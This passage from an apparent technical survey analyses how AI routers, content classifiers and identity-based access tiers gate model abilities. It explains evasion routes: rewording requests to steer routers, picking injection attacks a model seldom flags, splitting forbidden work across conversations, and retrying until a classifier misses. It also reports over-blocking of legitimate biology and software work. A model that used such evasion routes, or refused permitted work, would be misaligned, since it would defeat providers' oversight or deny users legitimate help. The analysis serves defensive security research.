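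The same routers sent nearly all simple coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, although the weak model could answer them equally well. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers choose mostly by a question's category rather than its difficulty. Harmful requests often look like ordinary writing tasks, which may explain why the routers send them to the weak model. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent 69.3% and 10.0% of the harmful requests to the stronger of their two models. Those figures matter for safety only if the smaller model is less well guarded.

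A router can explicitly take safeguards into account. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models by usefulness and by security, meaning how well they refused harmful requests and resisted malicious instructions. The two rankings differed widely. The model ranked first for security was ninth for usefulness, while another was fourth for usefulness and ninth for security.

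Their router, SCRouter, estimates the probability w that a request is security-sensitive. It then scores each model by combining its predicted usefulness U and security S, before allowing for cost:

```
score = (1 − w) × U + w × S
```

Suppose model A has a usefulness of 0.8 and a security of 0.3, and model B has 0.5 and 0.9. For a request with w = 0.9, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.86, so the request goes to the more secure model. If different wording lowered w to 0.1, A would score 0.75 and B 0.54, and the same request would go to the less secure model. The router computes w from the request, so the requester's text affects how much security counts.

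Browsers solved a similar problem by never letting a guess about a file's type raise its privileges. That rule requires ranking the options by privilege, which may not be possible with two models, because the strong model can do more but may also refuse more. Shafran and colleagues mention sending suspicious questions to the weak model as one way to handle them. This would save money, but if the weak model also had weaker safeguards, it would give someone with a harmful request what they wanted.

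*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing the decision on information that the application controls, such as the type of task its code declares, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of safety rules. A router that can relax its own rules should not do so based on a user's text. This may lose little precision, because the routers Kassem and colleagues tested relied largely on category anyway. *Smart Model Routing* also warns about routers that learn from their own past decisions, because an attacker who sends enough requests may be able to influence later versions.

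Another option follows from the checked endorsement in the embargo service. An operator can let the text of a request choose among models if the requester is entitled to use all of them and the models have equivalent safeguards, tools and data. An attacker could still affect cost and quality but would gain no privileges.

VeriRouter, Yao and colleagues' system, lets a customer check that the router picked an eligible model and passed on the request and answer faithfully, without revealing the router's private data. This protects customers from a dishonest router that charges for an expensive model and uses a cheap one, but it doesn't stop a user from steering the choice of model. The eligible models are those associated with stored questions similar to the customer's. If a user words a request so that it resembles the wrong stored questions, the router can follow its rule exactly and the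 proof will still be valid.

### What routing for safety gains

An operator could also use a router to send each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully, or more simply, use one safe model for everything. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much routing improves on using a single safe model, mainly using published results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories of harm.

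The comparison depends on how the evaluator picks the single model. Some evaluations pick the one that did best on the test itself, which no operator could know beforehand. Bhatti and Vaddina compared this with picking a model from separate training data. They repeatedly withheld whole categories of request from training and used those categories for the test. The figures show the average share of requests that received harmful answers:

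| Models available | One model, picked with hindsight | One model, picked in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

Routing appears to do worse than the hindsight choice but slightly better than a choice an operator could actually make, though the median difference in the second comparison was zero. The small gain came almost entirely from choosing a better single model. The router, tuned on the training categories, nearly always sent every unfamiliar request to the same model.

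The router did much better when the training and test requests came from the same categories, beating even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Its predictions were also more accurate for familiar categories. Given one harmful and one harmless outcome for a model, it ranked the harmful one as riskier about 86% of the time, compared with 65% for unfamiliar categories and 50% for guessing. Attackers choose what to send, so an operator can't count on their requests being familiar.

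The advantage of hindsight varied considerably between datasets. Of the seven collections of safety tests that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, only three met the criterion they had set in advance for showing that unfamiliar requests increased this advantage. The advantage also depended on how the answers were judged. With all 44 models available, it was 11.3 points when either of two AI judges could mark an answer as harmful, but 1.2 points when only one of them judged the answers.

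Zhang, Huang and colleagues report larger benefits from routing each request separately. SCRouter closed 60.9% of the gap between random choice and perfect choice, and its medium-sized version closed 50.2% on questions from new sources. But these figures don't measure improvement over a well-chosen single model. The new sources also covered the same broad types of security problem as the training data, so the results are compatible with Bhatti and Vaddina's finding that routers struggle with unfamiliar categories.

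If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the router might choose a model based on that harmless request, before the agent opens the page and encounters an injected instruction. The page would then be unable to influence the choice of model. CaMeL gains security in a similar way, by settling its plan before reading any data. However, a router that chooses this early cannot respond to what the page contains.

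On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injected instructions, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router making such an early choice would have reduced successful attacks by at most two percentage points compared with one model picked in advance. One reason is that the safest models already resisted nearly all the attacks. The result does not show what routing could gain if each model were vulnerable to different attacks.

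A system could instead switch models after the agent has read the page, for example if the agent reports nothing suspicious. In logged runs from another collection, attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs where the agent flagged the injected content and 63.1% of runs where it did not. But an attacker who knew that GPT-5.4 was answering could choose a published attack that it seldom flagged, which cut its flagging rate from 22.6% to 3.0%. Hiding the model's identity would make this choice harder, but Shafran and colleagues expect that response times could reveal which model a router has picked.

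Fewer flags sometimes led to less harm. Bhatti and Vaddina used the logs to simulate a controller that handed unflagged tasks to a fallback model. The attack then reduced harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, because one of the possible fallback models resisted nearly all the attacks. Without that model, the attack increased harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. They favour having a system outside the agent limit its actions, as CaMeL does, but did not test one.

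### Requests that share a model

Routing also happens inside some language models. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and in certain layers a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore be very large without using all of its parts for every token. Services commonly process several users' requests in one batch to use their hardware more efficiently.

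These two practices can let one user's request affect another's. Shafran and colleagues describe two 2024 papers on such attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona found a weakness that an attacker could use to deny service, and Yona, Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini found a way for an attacker to recover other users' prompts. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the denial of service to uneven load on the experts, and the leak to routing that depends on other requests in the batch. They also cite work in which hostile input suppressed experts important to a model's safety. That attack could work on the attacker's own request.

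An attacker can interfere with another user's request only if both requests are in the same batch and the attacker's tokens can affect how the model handles the victim's. This can happen if the tokens compete for limited places at an expert. If the model assigns each token independently and has room for all of them, that competition disappears, though requests may still affect each other's speed. It is unclear how many current commercial systems meet both conditions. That depends on the model's design and on how the company running it batches requests and how many tokens it lets each expert accept. A company could keep different customers' requests in separate batches, but smaller batches would use the hardware less efficiently.

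## Access to a model's abilities decided by identity or by a content classifier

A router chooses between models that may differ in their safeguards, whereas Anthropic offers a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Both start at the same price, so customers can't get Mythos just by paying more.

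The safeguards block access to substantial abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for a component of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Opus 5, a less able Claude model, did so in 131. Fable 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as Mythos 5.1, so only the safeguards keep its users from accessing the same ability.

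### What the account decides

Security professionals apply for access through a scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
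| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos. The launch announcement mentions only organisations, but an individual with a paid plan and a government photo ID can also apply for Defense Access. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

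On business accounts, an administrator usually assigns the approved tier to a role or to a workspace, a separate area of the company's account. The safeguards that apply then depend on identity, as established by the user's login or the program's credentials. Nothing a user types can move a request from an ordinary workspace into one with Red Team Access.

After approval, a customer's account determines which rules apply, but the classifiers and the model still apply those rules to the text of each request. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic warns that classifiers may also block work that a customer's tier allows. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester still faces the usual biology safeguards, for which there is a separate Life Sciences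 Verification Program.

An approved company could become a confused deputy. If it built a public chatbot on its own access, strangers could use abilities that Anthropic had granted only to the company. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for any service to customers. A company's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf if the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A defensive product may qualify if its customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can write prompts. Unlike Amazon's external ID, which lets a cloud vendor state which customer it is acting for, Anthropic's rule keeps customers from controlling the deputy.

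Even after the account has been checked, the model may follow text that someone else wrote. A malware analyst's agent has to open hostile files, and any instructions in them reach a model running with the analyst's looser safeguards. Whoever wrote the files can't choose the privilege domain, but may influence what the model does inside it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Important permissions should therefore come from the account rather than from text in the conversation.

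### What the request decides

The wording of a request largely determines which abilities Fable's users get. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening for cybersecurity. First, a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and picks out traffic that appears related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines that traffic, and the outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. An attacker still influences what the probe measures, even though it doesn't work from the words directly, because the words produce the activations.

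Another model usually answers a blocked request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to Claude have to configure this fallback themselves. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

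This fallback avoids a problem with the cost routers, which often sent harmful requests to a model more likely to answer them. Opus 4.8 is less able than Fable at the tasks the safeguards cover, so a flag lowers the requester's privileges. But an unflagged request still gets Fable, which is the kind of access by exclusion that Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

Anthropic compensates by blocking more than it considers dangerous. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, which let people in other fields use the model while work on the classifier continued. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts, created new training data from the rules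 and retrained the classifier.

The revised classifier, announced on 7 August, allowed many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Separating harmful research from useful research is difficult because both can involve the same steps. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism the vaccine protects against.

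In cybersecurity, Anthropic bases one of its limits on the material a user supplies. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code for their own systems, while attackers often don't. The type of material is easier to recognise than a user's intentions, but it is only a rough guide to them. A defender may need to examine a compiled program from a supplier, and an attacker can download the source code of any open-source project.

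### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's programme also ties access to an account. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Approved individuals need an eligible plan, a verified identity and hardware security keys, which are small devices that prove who is logging in. People with access through a company must work in the approved organisation or workspace, and in the intended project if they use the programming interface.

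Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee approval. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This requires predicting what an applicant will do, partly from what the applicant writes. An applicant can lie on the form, but the company decides before any particular request is made, and a reviewer can ask for evidence.

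OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form, says the company expects these checks to reduce the risk of misuse considerably when combined with its existing cybersecurity safeguards, but doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. Approved organisations also accept an additional contract. Like Anthropic, OpenAI thus uses identity to supplement its screening of requests.

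### Published error rates

A classifier can miss a prohibited request or flag a legitimate one. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for both errors. On a collection of harmful cybersecurity examples, the classifiers "fully saturate" the evaluation, meaning they reached the top of its scale. To measure wrongful blocking, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model select the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

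A top score on a fixed collection is reassuring about the examples in it, but it can't measure further improvement or reveal attacks that the collection lacks. Anthropic therefore describes bypassing the safeguards as extremely difficult, not impossible. A separate test of requests to find software flaws used traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample may underrepresent requests that such probes miss. A language model labeled both traffic samples, and its mistakes would affect the measured error rates.

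The best-known figure for biology is that Anthropic's August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Because this figure is relative, the rate could have fallen from 20% of some group of requests to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. The figure also includes justified fallbacks, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

Fable's safety margin is deliberately wide. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes an attempt to translate salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA data, from one programming language into another. Fable 5 immediately flagged the request and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8, although the task was software engineering and only the program's purpose was biological. This was in June, before the biology update.

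Anthropic's later Opus models have strong safeguards of their own. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about removing human DNA from clinical samples to study the microbes in them. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did all the open-weight models tested, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. An expert in the technique scored the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. This was one question and one grader, but it shows that a researcher who is refused may turn to a model whose developer can't control access to it.

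### An illustrative base-rate example

Even a seemingly small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier misses 5% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

```
caught           = 0.95  × 100      = 95
missed           = 0.05  × 100      = 5
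wrongly flagged  = 0.001 × 999,900  ≈ 1,000

prohibited share of flagged requests = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%
```

About eleven of every twelve flags fall on legitimate requests. Catching the five prohibited requests that the classifier missed would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

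A flag on its own is therefore weak evidence that a user is malicious, and closing every flagged account would punish mostly innocent people. Switching to another model is a milder response, but it can still spoil a long task. If an agent makes 200 legitimate requests, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 18%. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since a project that triggers one will often trigger more.

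Identity checks can reduce this burden because false alarms tend to cluster among people with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous subjects. Suppose verified security researchers and biologists sent 900 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged requests in the example, and none of the prohibited ones. If the service exempted these users, the remaining flags would cover 95 prohibited requests and 100 legitimate ones, so almost half would be correct. The improvement depends on verified users sending no prohibited requests. If some do, the exemption also removes a check on the people with the most access.

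### What identity checks cost

An identity rule can be impossible to apply at the scale of a public service. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Patro, three days later the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos that barred Anthropic from serving anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not practically verify every user's citizenship, so it withdrew the models entirely. It restored access after the government lifted the controls.

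Voluntary programmes avoid the need to check everyone, but they favour applicants who already have credentials. Anthropic's programme isn't open to people on the free plan. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered as a business for at least a year. It also needs two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews.

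Checks can also fail for people who seem to qualify. A security researcher reported on OpenAI's user forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they had passed the identity check but were still refused access, and that Anthropic's programme had verified them instantly. Another user described a similar refusal in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* and said that support staff could do nothing. Two complaints can't show how common the problem is.

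Stolen accounts are a different risk, because a thief who logs in as an approved user faces only the safeguards applied to that user. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices and background checks. These measures make theft harder and limit how long a stolen key works, but they add work that a small team may struggle to do.

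An approved user may also misuse the access. By default, Anthropic requires customers in the programme to let it retain data for monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. Monitoring requires judging what people wrote, so the provider still faces the problem of classifying content, although it now knows whom to hold responsible.

A provider can avoid some of these drawbacks by offering a narrow service instead of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.2. Claude Security is available to all Claude Enterprise customers, who get the results of a restricted ability without being able to direct it freely, much as OpenSSH's monitor returns signatures without revealing the private key.

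### Abilities confined to removable parts

Fable's weights contain the restricted abilities, so a request that the classifier misses can reach them. A developer could instead train a model so that an ability sits in a removable part of the network.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing multiplies it by a mask that depends on the example:

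```
w := w − η × m(x) × g(x)
```

Here w is a weight, η is the step size, g(x) is the gradient for example x, and m(x) is the mask. In the simplest case, the mask is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. A developer could let virology texts change only a designated part of the network, then delete that part after training.

A simpler example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Masks could let images of 0 to 4 change only one part of the network and images of 5 to 9 change only another. If the separation were complete, deleting the first part would leave a network that recognised 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

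The method depends on labels, and nobody can label a huge training set perfectly. An unlabeled virology text could change the rest of the network, so some of what the model learned from it might survive the deletion.

Whole subjects such as virology are probably easier to separate than closely related skills. Finding a software flaw draws on the same knowledge as repairing one, so confining the first without harming the second may be much harder. Removal also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user puts in the prompt.

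Gradient routing makes part of a model removable but doesn't determine who gets access to that part. If a provider serves the complete model only to verified accounts, access depends on a credential, and other users can't restore the removed part by changing their prompts. If a classifier chooses between the complete and reduced models for each request, the request's text again influences the choice, as it does with Fable's fallback.

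### Adapters loaded for particular users

An adapter is a set of extra weights that a provider can load to change how a model behaves. Adapters are much smaller than the model, so a provider can store many and load different ones for different users.

Suppose a provider divides a collection of documents into groups and trains a separate adapter on each. For every question, the system could first rule out the adapters that the user's permissions don't cover, then pick the most relevant of the rest. The question's text would influence the selection, but only among adapters the user may access, as with the checked endorsement in the embargo service. This would protect only what the adapters add, so anything already in the underlying model would remain available to everyone.

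A provider could instead give authorised users a secret key as a credential to include in their prompts, and train the model to use its restricted knowledge only when the key is present. Access would then depend on the model's learned response to text, and the restricted knowledge would stay in the weights for every user. Ordinary software could check the same key exactly before loading an adapter, and the key would never need to reach the model.

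## Which conditions of kernel isolation a classifier can meet

A kernel and a classifier gate can both sit between a request and the thing requested. What can be proved about each depends mostly on the information it uses to decide.

### What a kernel consults

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need the processor's most privileged mode. It has around 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 20 million in Linux, according to Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

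A program on seL4 needs a capability, in Hardy's sense, to affect anything outside itself. The kernel keeps these capabilities in tables in its own memory, and a program refers to one by its position in a table. Suppose position 1 in a program's table holds permission to read a page of memory, and position 2 holds permission to send messages to a printer driver. When the program tries to send a message through position 2, the kernel identifies the running program from its own records, looks in that program's table and confirms that the entry permits sending. It then performs the operation "with no further questions asked", as the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts it. If the program tries to write through position 1, the kernel refuses, because that entry permits only reading. If it tries to use position 7, the kernel finds nothing there, so a program can't gain a capability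 by inventing a position.

For ordinary memory accesses, the processor consults page tables, which list the memory each program may use. The kernel controls these tables too.

The program's request affects the result because the program picks the position, but it can pick only among capabilities it already holds, much as a requester in the repaired embargo service could choose only data that was open to everyone. Programs can also change the tables, for instance by passing on a capability, if they hold another capability that permits the change.

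### What the seL4 proofs establish

In 2009 the seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This took about 25 person-years. Two later proofs show that the specification provides security.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that a program can change only the data that a policy lets it change, and that it cannot gain more authority than the policy gives it. The policy states who may do what to whom, and must meet certain conditions for the proof to apply. One condition is that no untrusted program may have complete control over another, since separating the two would then be pointless.

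The 2013 proof, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, concerns secrets. It divides the system into partitions and assumes that every program running after start-up is malicious, that these programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows all the code. The theorem compares two possible states of the system, s and t, from the point of view of a partition p. In simplified form:

```
if   s and t agree on the contents of p, on the scheduler's records,
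     and on every partition that may send information to p
then after n steps from each, they still agree on the contents of p
```

Suppose partition A holds a secret number and may not send anything to partition B. If the system runs once with the number 2 and once with the number 3, B's contents will be the same both times, so nothing the proof covers can reveal the number to B.

seL4's original scheduler, which decides which program runs next, did not isolate partitions, so Murray and colleagues had to add a new one before they could complete the proof. The new scheduler gives each partition a fixed share of time in a fixed order, so nothing a partition does can affect which partition comes next. Inside a partition, it still chooses among programs based on their priority and whether they are ready to run, because that choice reveals nothing to programs outside the partition. If a partition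 has nothing to do, the processor sits idle until the next partition's turn.

The proof also exposed less obvious channels. seL4 deletes an object along with the last capability to it, so a program could learn about other partitions' capabilities by deleting its own. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions. They also had to rule out ordinary device interrupts, so drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.

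Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

### Assumptions and bad policies

The proofs depend on parts of the system that they do not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware itself. Devices that write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs hold only if these devices are absent or well behaved.

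Timing channels are the main gap in secrecy. Two partitions may share a cache, a small fast memory, and one can learn about the other by timing its own memory accesses. A partition can also delay the next one slightly by calling the kernel just before its own time slice ends. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can remove all such channels on modern hardware, so designers should reduce the leakage according to the risk.

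Experience supports both the proofs and the warnings about their limits. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no integrity defects in the verified code since the integrity proof was finished, but small defects in every class of unverified kernel code.

A correct kernel enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. If an administrator gives an untrusted program write access to the billing records, the program can overwrite them without violating any theorem proved about the kernel. Heiser therefore limits the security guarantees to correctly configured systems.

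Sewell and colleagues describe a device in which one component keeps changing the configuration. The device connects a terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications, without letting information pass between the networks. A large, untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager shuts down that copy, starts a fresh one and connects it to the other network.

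The kernel keeps each copy of Linux within its limits, but the integrity theorem does not restrict the router manager, the device's selector, because it has access to every network. Someone has to verify separately that the router manager makes the right connections. If a classifier replaced it and chose a network by reading the traffic, the theorems about the kernel would still hold even when the classifier chose wrongly.

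### A classifier against the reference monitor's requirements

Anderson required a reference monitor to run on every access, to resist tampering, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

A provider can make a classifier run on every request. Requests to a hosted model arrive at the provider's servers, where ordinary software can send each one through the classifier and block any that lack a verdict. An agent may read a hostile web page after the first request, so the classifier has to check what the agent reads and writes as well as what the user types. In a two-stage gate such as Fable's, only the first stage examines everything, so a request it misses never reaches the second.

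A classifier can also be protected from tampering. Its weights and threshold can stay on a machine that users cannot write to, and a kernel such as seL4 could isolate it from the rest of the software. The main exception is retraining on users' traffic, which may let an attacker change the classifier gradually by sending suitable requests.

The last requirement is the difficult one. Nobody has verified a content classifier for all inputs in the way that seL4's developers verified their kernel. Size used to be enough to explain this, because a large neural network has far more parts than a small kernel and proofs took a great deal of work. That explanation is weaker now that AI can write large proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.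 Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the software behind the Signal messaging app.

A kernel has far too many possible states to test, but a proof covers them because it reasons from a specification. A classifier also has too many possible inputs to test, since there are 10^50 ways to string together ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of inputs therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between a classifier and a kernel either.

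A classifier has no adequate specification to be verified against. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if a small checking program confirms it against a specification that people have approved. seL4's specification can define an authorised write exactly, in terms of capabilities and access rights, but no comparable definition exists for a harmful request. Engineers could prove that the classifier's code multiplies its weights correctly, never crashes and always runs before the model answers. These proofs would be useful, but a classifier with all three properties could still approve a request it should have refused.

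A classifier also differs from a kernel in a way that Anderson's three requirements do not capture, because he assumed that other measures had already identified the user. The two decisions can be written like this:

```
kernel:      allow if  table(caller) contains the requested right
classifier:  allow if  score(text) < threshold
```

In the first line, the requester chooses which right to ask for but cannot write the table, whereas in the second, the requester writes the text from which the classifier calculates the score. An attacker can therefore look for wording that the classifier scores wrongly, without having to tamper with the classifier or avoid it.

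### A filter with less time than the model

Better training can reduce those errors, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter cannot always eliminate them. For some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time however many computers work on it but that its creator can do quickly. The standard version squares a number repeatedly and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n:

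```
f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n
```

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who knows only these numbers squares 2 ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step, and gets 16. The puzzle's creator also knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and so can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4. The creator then needs to compute only 2^4, which is also 16. With very large numbers, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time, so everyone except the creator has to do the squaring.

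In the proof, an attacker uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks like any other. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter has to answer sooner, so it can't even detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide the puzzle. It also uses a model built for the proof to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them. They also prove versions that defeat slower and more powerful filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

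Checking the model's answers has a similar limit. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result applies where harm is hard to recognise from the output. Otherwise, they note, building a filter would be trivial.

These theorems rule out a universal guarantee for filters that work only from outside the model. They don't show how often a particular classifier will fail on a particular model. They constrain a provider less if it can examine its own model's activations, as Anthropic does with probes, but that access doesn't provide a guarantee either.

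### Harmless answers that add up

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) identifies a problem that would remain even if all of a classifier's verdicts were correct. A user can ask for several acceptable things in separate conversations and combine the answers into something unacceptable. The paper's main example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also have ordinary uses, so a classifier could reasonably approve each one.

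The classifier has then run on every message but never on their combination. Examining an account's whole history would help, but the user could split the work across several accounts or providers. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method has practical limits, because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For example, a model doesn't reveal a secret by printing every letter of the alphabet, because somebody would need to know the secret already to put the letters in order.

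In the worst case they consider, the filter permits only two answers. A user who can get the model to choose between them according to a forbidden text learns one bit from each answer and could eventually recover the whole text. The attacker's flag in Rajani and colleagues' program also carried one bit, but in the other direction. Recovering a text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 answers, so a limit on requests would greatly slow the attack. The argument also assumes that the model can follow the instructions accurately and that nothing blocks them.

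Glukhov and colleagues give two further results. One applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable, so a filter for programs cannot always be right. Strictly, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but the long struggle to detect malicious software suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

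The other result concerns a model that can encode its answers in any way the user requests. A filter that sees only the encoded answer can't determine whether the user is able to decode it into something forbidden, so it would have to block everything to guarantee that nothing forbidden gets through. This proof doesn't cover a filter that also sees the user's instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and limit what each party can do. They propose security levels that rank each part of a system by how far it can be trusted. Each user has a fixed level, while many models and tools start at the lowest level and take on the level of the user or model that first prompts them. A tool would accept instructions only from a user or model at its own level or above, however they were worded. This rule is close to Biba's integrity policy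 from the 1970s, and it blocks much useful work for the same reason Biba's does. To recover some of that work, they suggest letting information cross between levels only in templates that people have already checked, such as a meeting request with blanks for the date and time.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The theoretical results don't rule out classifiers that work well in practice. Many published defences have appeared to work well, partly because their designers tested them on fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against either prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They adapted their attacks to each defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the adaptive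 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The study is strong evidence against relying on a low score from a fixed test. It is weaker evidence about a monitored commercial service, because a researcher attacking a published defence doesn't risk losing an account or being identified. It also covers only twelve defences, and newer models and classifiers may resist attacks better.

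### A rule and a rate

If a program lacks a capability, seL4 refuses its first attempt and its millionth for the same reason. A classifier has an error rate, so the number of attempts matters. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting past the classifier, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
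```

With p = 5% and k = 20, all 20 attempts fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At least one succeeds with probability 64%. Lower error rates help, but persistence can make up for them:

| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any success in 20 attempts below 5%, the classifier could miss no more than about 0.26% of them.

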